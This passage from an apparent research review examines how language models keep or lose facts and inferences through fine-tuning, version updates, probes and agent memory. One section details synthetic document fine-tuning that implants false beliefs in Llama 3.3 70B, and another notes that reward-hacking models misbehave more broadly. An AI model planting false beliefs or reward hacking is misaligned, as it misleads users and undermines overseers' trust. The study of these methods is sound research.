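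O'Neill and colleagues tested whether training on varied examples of a fact keeps a model from losing it when it learns other facts later. They taught a model one fact and then ten more, choosing the type of training separately for the first fact and the later ones. They repeated this with 24 different first facts. The table gives the model's strict accuracy on the first fact after the later training.

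| | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact from repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact from varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing how the model learned the later facts made an average difference of 37.6 points, while changing how it learned the first fact made a difference of −2.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So whether the model keeps a fact depends on how it is trained later, and teaching the fact well at first does not protect it.

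The size of the updates may be part of the explanation. Twenty-four steps on one sentence change the weights more in total than 24 steps on different texts, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this, so they can't say how much of the benefit comes from variety itself.

Successive updates can overwrite one another if they use the same directions in the weights, but such overlap can hardly have caused most of the forgetting, because the updates were already almost perpendicular. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that pushed each new update to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. AlphaEdit, the editing method that confines each change to directions that protected facts don't use, rests on a similar idea. With the penalty, the average overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.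 Accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, which is not a clear improvement.

### Traces of facts that the model can no longer use

O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log probability that the model gave to a standard statement of each fact. They scaled it so that 0 was the value in the original model and 1 was the value just after the model had learned the fact. In the runs with repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the model finally failed every question about a fact. The median value in those cases was still 0.69.

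Because the scale is logarithmic, 69% is less than it sounds. Suppose that learning a fact makes its statement a million times as probable. If 69% of the increase remains, the statement is about 14,000 times as probable as it was originally, but only about one-seventieth as probable as it was just after the model learned the fact.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost access to these facts rather than lost the facts themselves. The wrong answers offer some support, since 225 of the 327 about the forgotten facts contained material from a fact the model had learned later. It seems that the model drew on the newer fact when answering, while the older one remained somewhere in its weights.

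If an update has erased a fact, the model has to be taught it again, but if the model merely fails to retrieve the fact, a hint or a reworded question might bring it back. O'Neill and colleagues cite work on edited models in which blocking fewer than 10% of the edited weights reversed over 70% of the edits. But they did not show that the forgotten facts in their own models could be recovered.

The trace is also weak evidence of belief. The model may only have become familiar with the word "Zorvathine" and the phrases that go with it, which would make "Zorvathine does not melt when cooled" more probable too. Gradient steps often make a statement and its negation more probable together, so comparing the two probabilities would help to rule out mere familiarity. And if a belief is a disposition to answer and reason in certain ways, a model that fails every question about Zorvathine has lost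 the belief, even if a cue could restore it.

Erasure and lost access are both forms of premise loss while the model can't retrieve the fact. Giving the model premises in its prompt can show whether the links survived. O'Neill and colleagues did this with invented facts that the model had never learned. It answered 83.3% of the application and composition questions correctly before training, and 73.9% after twenty rounds of varied examples. When the prompt instead contained the twenty facts it had learned, it answered 77.4% correctly. Most of the inferences had survived, but a loss of about nine points is too large to ignore.

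Some of that loss may not be link loss either. The question about the vessel requires a second premise, that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C, and the design does not test such premises separately. A model that answers wrongly when given the Zorvathine fact may have forgotten how cold liquid nitrogen is, or it may know both facts and fail to combine them. Forgetting is quite possible, because the same models' average score on a general test of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Asking "How cold is liquid nitrogen?" before and after the training would distinguish the two causes.

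### False facts taught through documents

The invented facts above came in a couple of dozen short texts at most. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses tens of thousands. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to make Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, believe things that are false. For each false fact they proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with supporting background and some of its consequences.
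2. Language models generated 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model on the whole collection.

One objection to model editing is that a single sentence stating a new fact doesn't determine what else would change if it were true. The long description addresses this because it can specify those consequences, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

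They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds. Some were events just after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were plausible events from before that date. A third kind were technical claims only an expert would doubt, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. The rest were egregiously false, like the inverse cube law.

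Slocum and colleagues wanted to measure belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. One part of this is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. Suppose it has learned that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. One of their questions asks roughly how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. To be consistent with the false fact, the model should reason that hotter ovens wear out sooner and so cost more to maintain. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and skipped unclear answers.

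The researchers also tested whether the belief survives a challenge. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. For comparison, they tried to implant the same facts with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt (a standing instruction), using the most persuasive of twenty prompts.

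| | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in indirectly related tasks | Usually | Seldom | Usually, but less for egregious facts |
| Keeps it under challenge | Often gives it up | Seldom | Usually, but not for some egregious facts |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, which can link only one subject to one object at a time. Slocum and colleagues had to split each description into single sentences for it, and many of those sentences fitted the format badly. Still, more rewrites of each sentence did not consistently help.

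Longer reasoning did not undo the beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and told it to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). The model changed its position in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that training may not have taught current models to question their own firm beliefs, so a future model could do better.

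### How deep the beliefs went

Some implanted beliefs appeared in one setting but not in another. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. So the premise was available for some derivations and not for others, with no update in between. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that implanted beliefs may still vary between settings in this way, and that the model may only be playing a role. To find out whether the method has worked, a researcher has to establish what the model believes, which is as hard for an implanted belief as for any other.

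The probe results were mixed. Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary probe on general knowledge. It mostly classified the implanted facts, except for the most egregious, as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. They then implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe to tell truth from falsehood among such statements. This probe picked out most of the false facts, but missed all those set after the end of the training data and three of the five set before it. Even when a probe picks out a false fact, it may be detecting something other than disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often, and the probe could be detecting the effect of those words on the model.

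Variety mattered here as it did in the twenty-fact experiment. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on indirect ones. The two experiments used models of very different sizes, and one used thousands of times more text than the other, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that variety matters.

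How trustworthy the documents looked had surprisingly little effect. Labelling every document as false weakened only the model's beliefs in egregiously false claims. But when the model was trained on conversations that told it to pretend the false fact was true, it did not believe the fact afterwards. Slocum and colleagues suspect that such training changes how the model plays a role without changing its normal answers.

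The recipe also ties the fact partly to a cue, a short marker at the start of each document that the model sees but does not learn to produce. The marker keeps the model from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a later version that drops the marker, because the model partly suppresses the fact when the marker is absent. This suppression is a mild, deliberate form of lost access, and a tester who saw only the suppressed answers could mistake it for a failure to learn.

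Training on synthetic documents does not always break a link that a model has already formed. Models that learn to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how their training tasks are scored, sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways too, perhaps because they associate cheating with being bad. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find the flaws. This did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

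### Damage to other beliefs

Slocum and colleagues mainly tested what a model does with the false fact. Inferential stability also depends on what happens to the rest of what the model knows. The best evidence on this is an informal study of smaller Llama models trained on three egregious false facts, which one researcher described in a forum post.

A probe gave each of 40 simple statements a probability of being true. In the model with eight billion weights, true statements averaged 0.90 and false ones 0.02 before further training, a difference of 0.88. Training on false facts reduced the difference to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the fact. Fitting a new probe did not remove this drop. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the difference almost unchanged.

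The post concludes that false facts specifically make truth and falsehood less distinct inside a model. Its results make this uncertain, because training on mathematics problems, which contained no deliberate falsehoods, reduced the difference to 0.75. A large change of subject may be enough to cause the effect. It is also unclear whether the model's answers got worse. If they did, this would be widespread premise loss.

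The post also found that new beliefs did not always spread to their consequences. In the larger model, the probe's reading for the false baking instructions rose by 0.38, while its average reading for statements that the instructions made more likely fell by 0.02. In the smaller model, which has three billion weights, these readings rose by 0.53 and 0.27, respectively. But the smaller model's beliefs about unrelated statements also changed more, so its beliefs about the consequences may have changed only as part of a broader shift.

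### Stories and questions with several steps

If varied texts make a fact more usable, training that requires the model to use the fact should work better still. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) present each new fact as a short news story, such as one reporting that an invented executive, Robert Sterling, has become head of McDonald's. The model then writes questions that combine the story with something it already knows, such as what slogan Sterling's company uses. A copy of the original model answers them with the story in its prompt, and the model in training learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story.

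Gao and colleagues tested this on 38 realistic facts about invented people and relocated companies, and on 341 facts that contradict the real world, such as "baseball comes from Japan". They kept only questions that the models could answer from the old facts before training, so the test was whether an inference the model could already draw still worked with a new premise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-32B when it reasoned in writing first.

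| Training | Realistic facts | Realistic, with two or three new facts at once | Facts that contradict the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.6 | 20.8 | 14.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions | 83.5 | 37.5 | 27.1 |
| Stories and direct questions, learning answers only | 92.0 | 84.4 | 41.8 |
| Stories and multi-step questions, learning answers only | 94.4 | 99.0 | 43.6 |
| Stories and multi-step questions, learning the reasoning too | 89.8 | 58.3 | 83.0 |

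The multi-step questions add little when the model is learning a single realistic fact. They help more when it must combine several new facts, or when a new fact contradicts something it learned earlier.

When new facts contradicted its earlier beliefs, a model that had learned only the answers got 89.0% right if it replied at once but 43.6% if it reasoned in writing first. Gao and colleagues found that it often recalled the new fact, called it "fictional" and returned to its old belief. This is arguably a justified withdrawal. One of the test's facts is that Japan's official language is Swedish, and a model trained on a great deal of text about the country has good reason to reject that. Slocum and colleagues saw few such reversals in the same model, but they had trained it on far more text about each fact.

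When the model learned the teacher's reasoning, replacing each story with a bare sentence cut the score on realistic facts from 89.8% to 0.7%. The teacher had treated the sentence as something the user wanted it to assume, and the student learned to do the same. When the model learned only answers and replied without written reasoning, a bare sentence worked as well as a story (95.2% against 93.8%), so the paper's claim that stories always help is too strong.

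To see how updates accumulate, Gao and colleagues divided the facts into five batches and trained the model on one batch after another. On the contradictory facts, the model answered 91.2% of the multi-step questions correctly after the first batch. After the fifth, it answered 82.9% of the questions on the four earlier batches correctly, compared with 14.2% for AlphaEdit. The 82.9% is far better than the 46% in the twenty-fact experiment, but this model was eight times as large and went through only five rounds of training.

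For the realistic facts, Gao and colleagues separately tested the old facts that serve as the other premise in the multi-step questions, along with other facts about the same subjects. The model got 97.0% of these right before training and 95.2% after the fifth batch, so forgotten background knowledge can explain few of its failures.

Combining new facts with one another was harder. One question was who heads the government of the city where the developer of Android has its headquarters. Answering it requires two new facts, that Google has moved to New York and who the city's new mayor is. With written reasoning, the model answered 99.0% of such questions correctly after learning all the realistic facts together, but only 54.2% after learning them in five batches. There were only 32 of these questions, and without written reasoning, learning in batches did not lower the score. When asked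 directly, the model trained in batches could still state 97.6% of the facts from earlier batches, again with written reasoning, so a test of single facts would not have revealed the problem.

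## Replacing one model version with the next

Developers regularly replace a language model with a new version, which may differ in its training data, its size and every weight. Fine-tuning a model on a series of facts can make it forget the earlier ones, and a new version can also lose correct answers, even if it is better on average. Sheng and Lu (2026) compared pairs of versions question by question in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 scored 8.2 percentage points higher than Qwen2. It correctly answered about 520 questions that Qwen2 had got wrong, but got 274 wrong that Qwen2 had answered correctly.

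A new model version can get questions wrong that the old one got right, partly because a model often scores its answer only slightly above the next best. Retraining shifts all the scores a little, so a close decision can change even if the new training data had nothing to do with the question. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which deals with classifiers, adds that these new errors are most likely when the new version has to distinguish more categories than the old one.

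### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is a question that the old version answers correctly and the new version answers wrongly. Studies measure the rate of negative flips in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Sheng and Lu divide the number of flips by the number of questions that the old version got right. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide it by the number of all questions, which gives a lower figure. For example, 365 of the 3,000 multiple-choice answers flipped between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which is 12.2% of all the questions but 29.3% of the 1,245 that Qwen2.5 had got right. Dividing by the old version's correct answers comes closer to measuring inferential stability, because a system can lose only inferences it could draw before.

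*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's answers before and after a stage of training. An answer counts as a flip if a judge, usually another language model, rates it as worse than the earlier answer to the same prompt, so a flipped answer need not be wrong. The flip rate is the share of all prompts whose answers flipped.

### Predicting which answers will flip

Sheng and Lu studied five updates in detail. All were between open models with seven to nine billion weights, released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong.

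| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 24.7% (Gemma 1.1 to 2) | 29.3% (Qwen2.5 to 3) |
| GPQA (harder multiple choice) | 29.4% (Llama 3 to 3.1) | 47.2% (Gemma 1.1 to 2) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6% (Qwen2.5 to 3) | 23.6% (Mistral 0.2 to 0.3) |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2% (Qwen2.5 to 3) | 55.2% (Mistral 0.2 to 0.3) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10.4% (Qwen2 to 2.5) | 25.4% (Gemma 1.1 to 2) |
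| MBPP (programming) | 10.1% (Llama 3 to 3.1) | 14.0% (Mistral 0.2 to 0.3) |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and test. The new Mistral version scored slightly higher on MATH than the old one, although it got more than half of the problems the old version had answered correctly wrong.

Some of these losses hardly matter. The old versions got only about 30% of the GPQA questions right, and guessing would give 25%, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A new version that guesses again on those questions will, on average, get three out of four wrong.

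If an operator knew which answers were likely to flip, it could send those requests to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu therefore looked for warning signs in the models' behaviour. Some signals, such as a version's confidence in its answer, describe a single version. Others compare the two, such as likelihood drift, which measures how much more probability the new version assigns to its own answer than the old version does. They scored each signal by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, where guessing gives 0.5.

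No signal worked for every benchmark and update. The new version's low confidence was a good warning sign on MMLU-Pro, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 in all five updates. On HumanEval, its AUC was 0.80 for the update to Qwen3 but 0.42, worse than guessing, for the update to Gemma 2. Adding likelihood drift raised the AUC by 0.22 for the Gemma update but lowered it by 0.11 for the Mistral update. On MATH, likelihood drift helped in three of the five updates.

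Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the form of the answer may explain this. In their view, a model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer captures most of what matters because the answer is a single decision, whereas a program can fail at any line, and a model can write a faulty one fluently and confidently. Chance probably also contributed, since HumanEval had only 10 to 17 flips per update.

An operator also doesn't know which of the old version's answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the AUC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to about 0.6, presumably because confidence is also low on the many questions that both versions get wrong. In three trials, they used signals that compare the versions to send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old one. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one trial. In the other two, it repaired more than a quarter of the flips but lost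 about as many correct new answers.

### Training a new version to keep old answers

MUSCLE is meant for companies that adapt a general model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the general model changes, the company has to train a new adapter, and the new combination may get questions wrong that the old one got right. Echterhoff and colleagues therefore train the new adapter a second time. When the model predicts a word of the training text correctly, they push its probabilities towards those of the new version, and otherwise towards those of the old version, which may have predicted it correctly.

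On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, 10.3% of all answers flipped in the ordinary update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and 6.1% flipped with MUSCLE, a reduction of about 40%. Some of that reduction would be expected, because accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5% and a model that makes fewer mistakes will have fewer flips. But total errors fell by only 24%, which suggests that MUSCLE protected old answers in particular.

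MUSCLE helped much less when the new version was far better than the old one. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it reduced flips on the same test by 5%. On school mathematics, Phi 1 got 3.4% of the problems right, and training Phi 1.5 to resemble it lowered Phi 1.5's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%.

FlipGuard applies to a later stage, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer. In one common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. FlipGuard adds training on the better answer only if preference training has made that answer less probable than it was in the original model.

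Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers before and after DPO on a general set of preferences. It judged 39.9% of the answers to be worse after ordinary DPO, and 31.9% after DPO with FlipGuard. On a Chinese dataset about safety and responsibility, FlipGuard lowered the rate from 53.6% to 28.0%. Ordinary DPO also reduced the model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 39.9% to 5.5%, while DPO with FlipGuard reduced it to 24.7%. Applying FlipGuard's extra training to every answer, without its check, gave 24.0%, so the check itself made little difference to this score.

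Among later methods, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* tries to preserve the margins by which a classifier makes its decisions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) keeps a single model but lets it decline to answer, and sets the threshold for declining so that few originally correct answers are lost. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures flips after developers replace a retriever, the component that searches for documents relevant to a query. If the new retriever misses the right document, a language model can lose an answer even though its weights are unchanged, which would be a case of premise loss.

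### What a flipped answer leaves open

All these studies score only final answers, so a flip reveals little about inference. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 named the howler monkey. A model can answer that question from memory, so the flip may only mean that Qwen3 failed to recall a fact.

In another example, Judy teaches 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as (5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which equals (5 + 8) × 15 × 15, so it apparently counted one weekday instead of five. All the numbers were in the question, so Qwen3 did not have to recall them. But this may have been a single slip, and Qwen3 might solve the next similar problem correctly.

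An old version can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. A new version that no longer reasons that way may get the answer wrong even though its reasoning has improved. A new version can also keep giving a correct answer after it has lost the inference behind it, if it has memorised the conclusion.

### Asking for premises, link and conclusion separately

To find out whether an update has broken an inference, a tester can ask both versions for its parts. For the delivery program, the questions might be:

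- **Premise:** Where did this parcel leave from, and when?
- **Link:** Suppose a parcel left Lyon on Monday. When would it arrive?
- **Conclusion:** When will this parcel arrive?

If the old version answered all three correctly, the new version's answers suggest what has happened.

| Premise | Link | Conclusion | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Premise loss |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Link loss, unless the program has learned of something like a strike |
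| Right | Right | Wrong | Link loss of a narrower kind: the program can use the premise when the tester states it, but not when it has to recall it |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The program may have stored the conclusion or found another route to it |

The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation, so that one answer does not prompt the next. Both versions should get the same wording and the same limit on written reasoning. The test should use conclusions that a model is unlikely to have memorised. If the questions use formal rules, the tester does not need to allow for justified withdrawals of a conclusion.

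In an invented example, the old version completes 900 derivations, giving every premise and the conclusion correctly. The tester then asks the new version the same questions.

| Result with the new version | Derivations |
|---|---|
| No longer accepts a premise | 45 |
| Accepts the premises but misses the conclusion | 43 |
| Still completes the derivation | 812 |

The tester excludes the 45 cases of premise loss because they don't show whether the link survived. Of the remaining 855 derivations, 43 lost the link, a rate of 5%. Stating the missing premise in the prompt would test the link in the excluded cases too.

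Some of the 43 failures might have happened without an update, because a model does not always give the same answer twice. The tester therefore runs the old version again on the same 855 derivations. If it now misses 17 conclusions, or 2%, then about three percentage points of the link loss are due to the update. With a sample this size, that estimate is uncertain by nearly two points in either direction.

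If all 88 failures ended in a wrong answer, the rate of negative flips would be 88 / 900, or 9.8%. This is more than three times the link loss that the update caused.

The second run is useful only if the answers can vary. Sheng and Lu had each model always choose its most probable next word, which normally produces the same answer every time. With that setting, the tester should ask both versions reworded questions in the second run.

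### Reading beliefs inside two versions

The paired test relies on a model's answers, and a model may encode a premise without stating it. A tester could look for the premise with a probe instead, but a probe fitted to the old version may give wrong readings on the new one.

A probe trained on one model version sometimes still works on the next. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models to recognise harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. The direction in the models' activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.03. A direction rotated by 35° still has a cosine of 0.82 with the original, which can be enough to keep the two groups apart. However, these probes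 did not detect truth, and they partly reacted to alarming language. On a second test set, they flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not.

In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted truth probes to unmodified models and reused them after training the models on synthetic documents. They applied the probes to statements that various real and fictional things exist. The AUC for telling the real things from the fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 in Llama 3.3 70B.

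After the training, Qwen3-14B's answers gave Harry Potter an average 55% chance of being real, up from 1% before. The old probe's results may therefore at least partly reflect a model that no longer separated fact from fiction so clearly, rather than a failure of the probe to read the model.

Fitting a new probe to each version avoids this kind of misreading but can hide a real change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with versions trained further to act as assistants. One task was to judge whether statements were true, including statements with "not". Newly fitted probes told true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several of the base models answered poorly until the further training fixed their answers. The probes showed almost none of this improvement because they were already nearly perfect on the base models.

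Laubrock located the change by copying internal activity from one version into another. From the middle layers onwards, the improvement came from the part of the prompt after the statement, where the model processes the question, not from the statement itself. In another task, the models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes again separated human texts from AI texts well, but here the further training made the models' answers worse on average.

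A refitted probe learns from the tester's own labels, so it can find a trace of the truth that the model never uses. If it finds a premise that the new version no longer uses for anything, the tester may record link loss in the paired test when the model has in fact stopped accepting the premise. Such a premise would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model should use a belief to produce its output. A tester would do best to apply both the old probe and a refitted one and compare their readings with the model's answers.

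### Measuring stability without retraining

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a reading can depend on the probe alone. Its method, P-StaT, first trains a probe to separate true statements from all others. The others include false statements, statements about well-known fiction, and statements about invented things that no model has read about, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". It then retrains the probe with one of these groups labelled as true. A retraction is a true statement that the first probe accepts and the retrained probe rejects.

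Across 16 open models, labelling the unfamiliar inventions as true caused retractions for 32.7% of true statements about word meanings, compared with 4.1% for labelling familiar fiction as true. For statements about city locations, the figures were 2.1% and 0.4%. The models' weights and internal activity stayed the same throughout, so every retraction came from refitting the probe. No tester would choose such odd labels by accident, but the results for word meanings show how far a refitted probe can shift when the model has not changed.

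In a second experiment, the researchers put 100 statements from one of the groups in the prompt, instead of using a probe, and then asked the models whether a true statement was correct. When the prompt contained the unfamiliar inventions, the models retracted 36.3% of the true statements about cities. As with negative flips, the rate depends on the denominator. The models had initially accepted only 61% of the city statements, so they retracted 59% of the ones they had accepted.

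Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how well a belief P holds up when the model supposes other things that it does not reject. They build on Leitgeb's thesis that rational belief is stably high confidence, and define

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of all statements x).

Here x ranges over the other statements that the model believes or has no view on, and t is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements and Pr(P | x) stays above t for 170 of them, then γ(P) = 0.85. Applying a probe to the sentence "Given x, P" gives an estimate of Pr(P | x).

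They tested 12 models on the same three subjects: cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The probability of a belief on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability. They then paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model on each belief three times. The less stable belief shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, so the evidence from single combinations was weak. The size of the scores also depends on the type of probe and the method used to estimate the conditional probabilities.

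Neither study retrains a model between measurements. P-StaT varies the labels or the prompt, while graded stability varies the model's suppositions. Dies, Maynard and colleagues say that their method does not address changes in a model's internal representations.

A tester could calculate γ for two versions and compare them, but γ is an average over many statements, so a belief that fell below the threshold for ten of them and rose above it for ten others would keep the same score. A model may also keep a belief under a supposition that doesn't imply it. For example, a model that supposes that Surat is in India will still believe that Oslo is in Norway, but it has not inferred one from the other. The individual estimates of Pr(P | x) are more useful than γ for judging inferential stability. A tester could compare them between versions for pairs in which x implies P, but would have to check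 that the probe works equally well on both versions.

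## Conclusions stored in an agent's memory

An agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, often learns about its users by keeping written notes between sessions. Before it answers, it searches the notes and puts the relevant ones in the model's prompt. Saving a note does not change the model's weights, so learning one user's new address cannot damage the model's reasoning about anything else. But some notes are conclusions the model drew from earlier notes, and these can go out of date.

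Suppose a user tells an assistant that they live in Sydney. The assistant notes this, later recommends a restaurant in central Sydney for Friday dinners, and saves the recommendation. Then the user moves to San Francisco. If the assistant updates only the home city, the recommendation stays in its notes, and a search for "dinner" will still find it. The delivery program had the same fault when it kept "Wednesday" after losing the premise. The model may still be able to infer a suitable restaurant from the new city, but nothing prompts it to do so when its notes already contain an answer.

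*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much outdated conclusions reduce accuracy in a simulation. An assistant received 24 facts about supply chains, six of them wrong, and saved the conclusions it drew. The researchers later corrected the wrong facts. The assistant answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly with an outdated conclusion still in its notes, and 99.6% once the researchers removed it. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the errors came from the outdated content, not the extra text.

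### Following recorded links

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose a memory that records which notes depend on which. A "supports" link leads from a note to a claim based on it, and a "used by" link leads from a claim to a decision. When new evidence arrives, PACMI proceeds as follows:

1. It picks up to six notes that resemble the evidence. A language model classifies how the evidence relates to each one, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated, and fixed rules correct some of these labels.
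2. If the evidence updates a note that does not depend on another note, PACMI marks that note as superseded.
3. It follows the links from there. A claim at the end of a "supports" link now needs verification, and a decision at the end of a "used by" link becomes historical only. If several paths lead to the same note, the most severe label wins.
4. All other notes stay active. PACMI deletes nothing.

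| Note | Based on | Label after the move |
|---|---|---|
| The user lives in Sydney | The user's statement | Superseded |
| Restaurants in central Sydney are convenient for the user | The home city | Needs verification |
| The Friday recommendation is a restaurant in central Sydney | The claim about convenience | Historical only |
| The user's sister lives in Sydney | The user's statement | Active |

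The note about the sister resembles the superseded one, so a system that discarded notes by similarity might drop it. PACMI keeps it because no link leads to it.

The labels change how highly notes rank in a search. For a question about the present, PACMI adds 0.12 to the score of an active note and subtracts 0.22 from the score of a superseded one. For a question about the past, superseded notes get the larger bonus, so the assistant can still say where the user used to live. PACMI also checks the question for outdated assumptions. If the user asks for "somewhere near my flat in Sydney" after moving away, it adds a correction to the prompt.

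Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 short cases with three questions each. PACMI got three of the 300 answers wrong, while the best of five other methods got 29 wrong. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, where PACMI scored 97% and the other method 71%. A method that rewrote old notes in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because it had erased the evidence.

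Following the links contributed little to this result. Removing that step raised PACMI's errors from three to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Without the check on the question, it wrongly answered 50 of the 100 questions with outdated assumptions. Each case had only six old notes and the prompt had room for five, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. The links might matter more in a memory with thousands of notes. The benchmark also supplied all the links. It counted every dependent note as out of date, so it could not detect a system that discards too much.

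Wang and colleagues call PACMI "a truth maintenance system over natural-language agent memory" and list three differences from the systems of Doyle and de Kleer. First, a language model has to work out how new evidence relates to old notes. Second, the labels are graded, because an agent ranks its notes instead of accepting or rejecting them. Third, a withdrawn note remains available as history. The third difference is smaller than it sounds, since Doyle's store also kept the nodes it labelled OUT.

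A more important difference is that Doyle's store looks for another justification before it gives up a conclusion. Suppose the user had only moved to a nearby town and still worked in central Sydney. The restaurants there would still be convenient, and Doyle's store would keep that claim because the user's job still justifies it. PACMI would mark the claim as needing verification, because one of the paths to it starts from a superseded note.

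### Which conclusions need rebuilding

Marking every dependent note as doubtful is safe but wasteful. In the simulation by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards. They show that a memory can leave out many links and still catch every conclusion that becomes wrong, if it records a certificate for each conclusion. A certificate is a set of premises that guarantees the conclusion, whatever happens to the other premises. For example, if central Sydney is convenient for anyone who lives *or* works there, having an office there is a certificate by itself, so a memory that links the conclusion only to the office doesn't need to mark it as doubtful when the person moves home.

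Chae and colleagues asked a language model to record, for each conclusion, only the notes that materially supported it. In chains of five steps, following these links from notes to conclusions reached about half of all the dependent conclusions, but at least 95% of the outdated ones. Following the same number of randomly chosen links reached about two-thirds of the outdated ones.

They also prove that every stored conclusion will match the current facts after any series of corrections, under three conditions. The recorded links must include a certificate for each conclusion. After each correction, the system must rebuild everything the links lead to, in order, using all the current premises. It must also draw each conclusion correctly from its premises, which the proof assumes but a language model cannot guarantee. One of their two models made no mistakes on the simple rules in the main simulation,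 such as "at least two of these four facts are true", but the other made a few.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

If the assistant never recorded that the restaurant depended on the home city, PACMI has no link to follow. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plan. A change can be explicit, meaning that the new record names the one it replaces, or implicit, such as a new destination that makes a train recommendation useless without mentioning the train.

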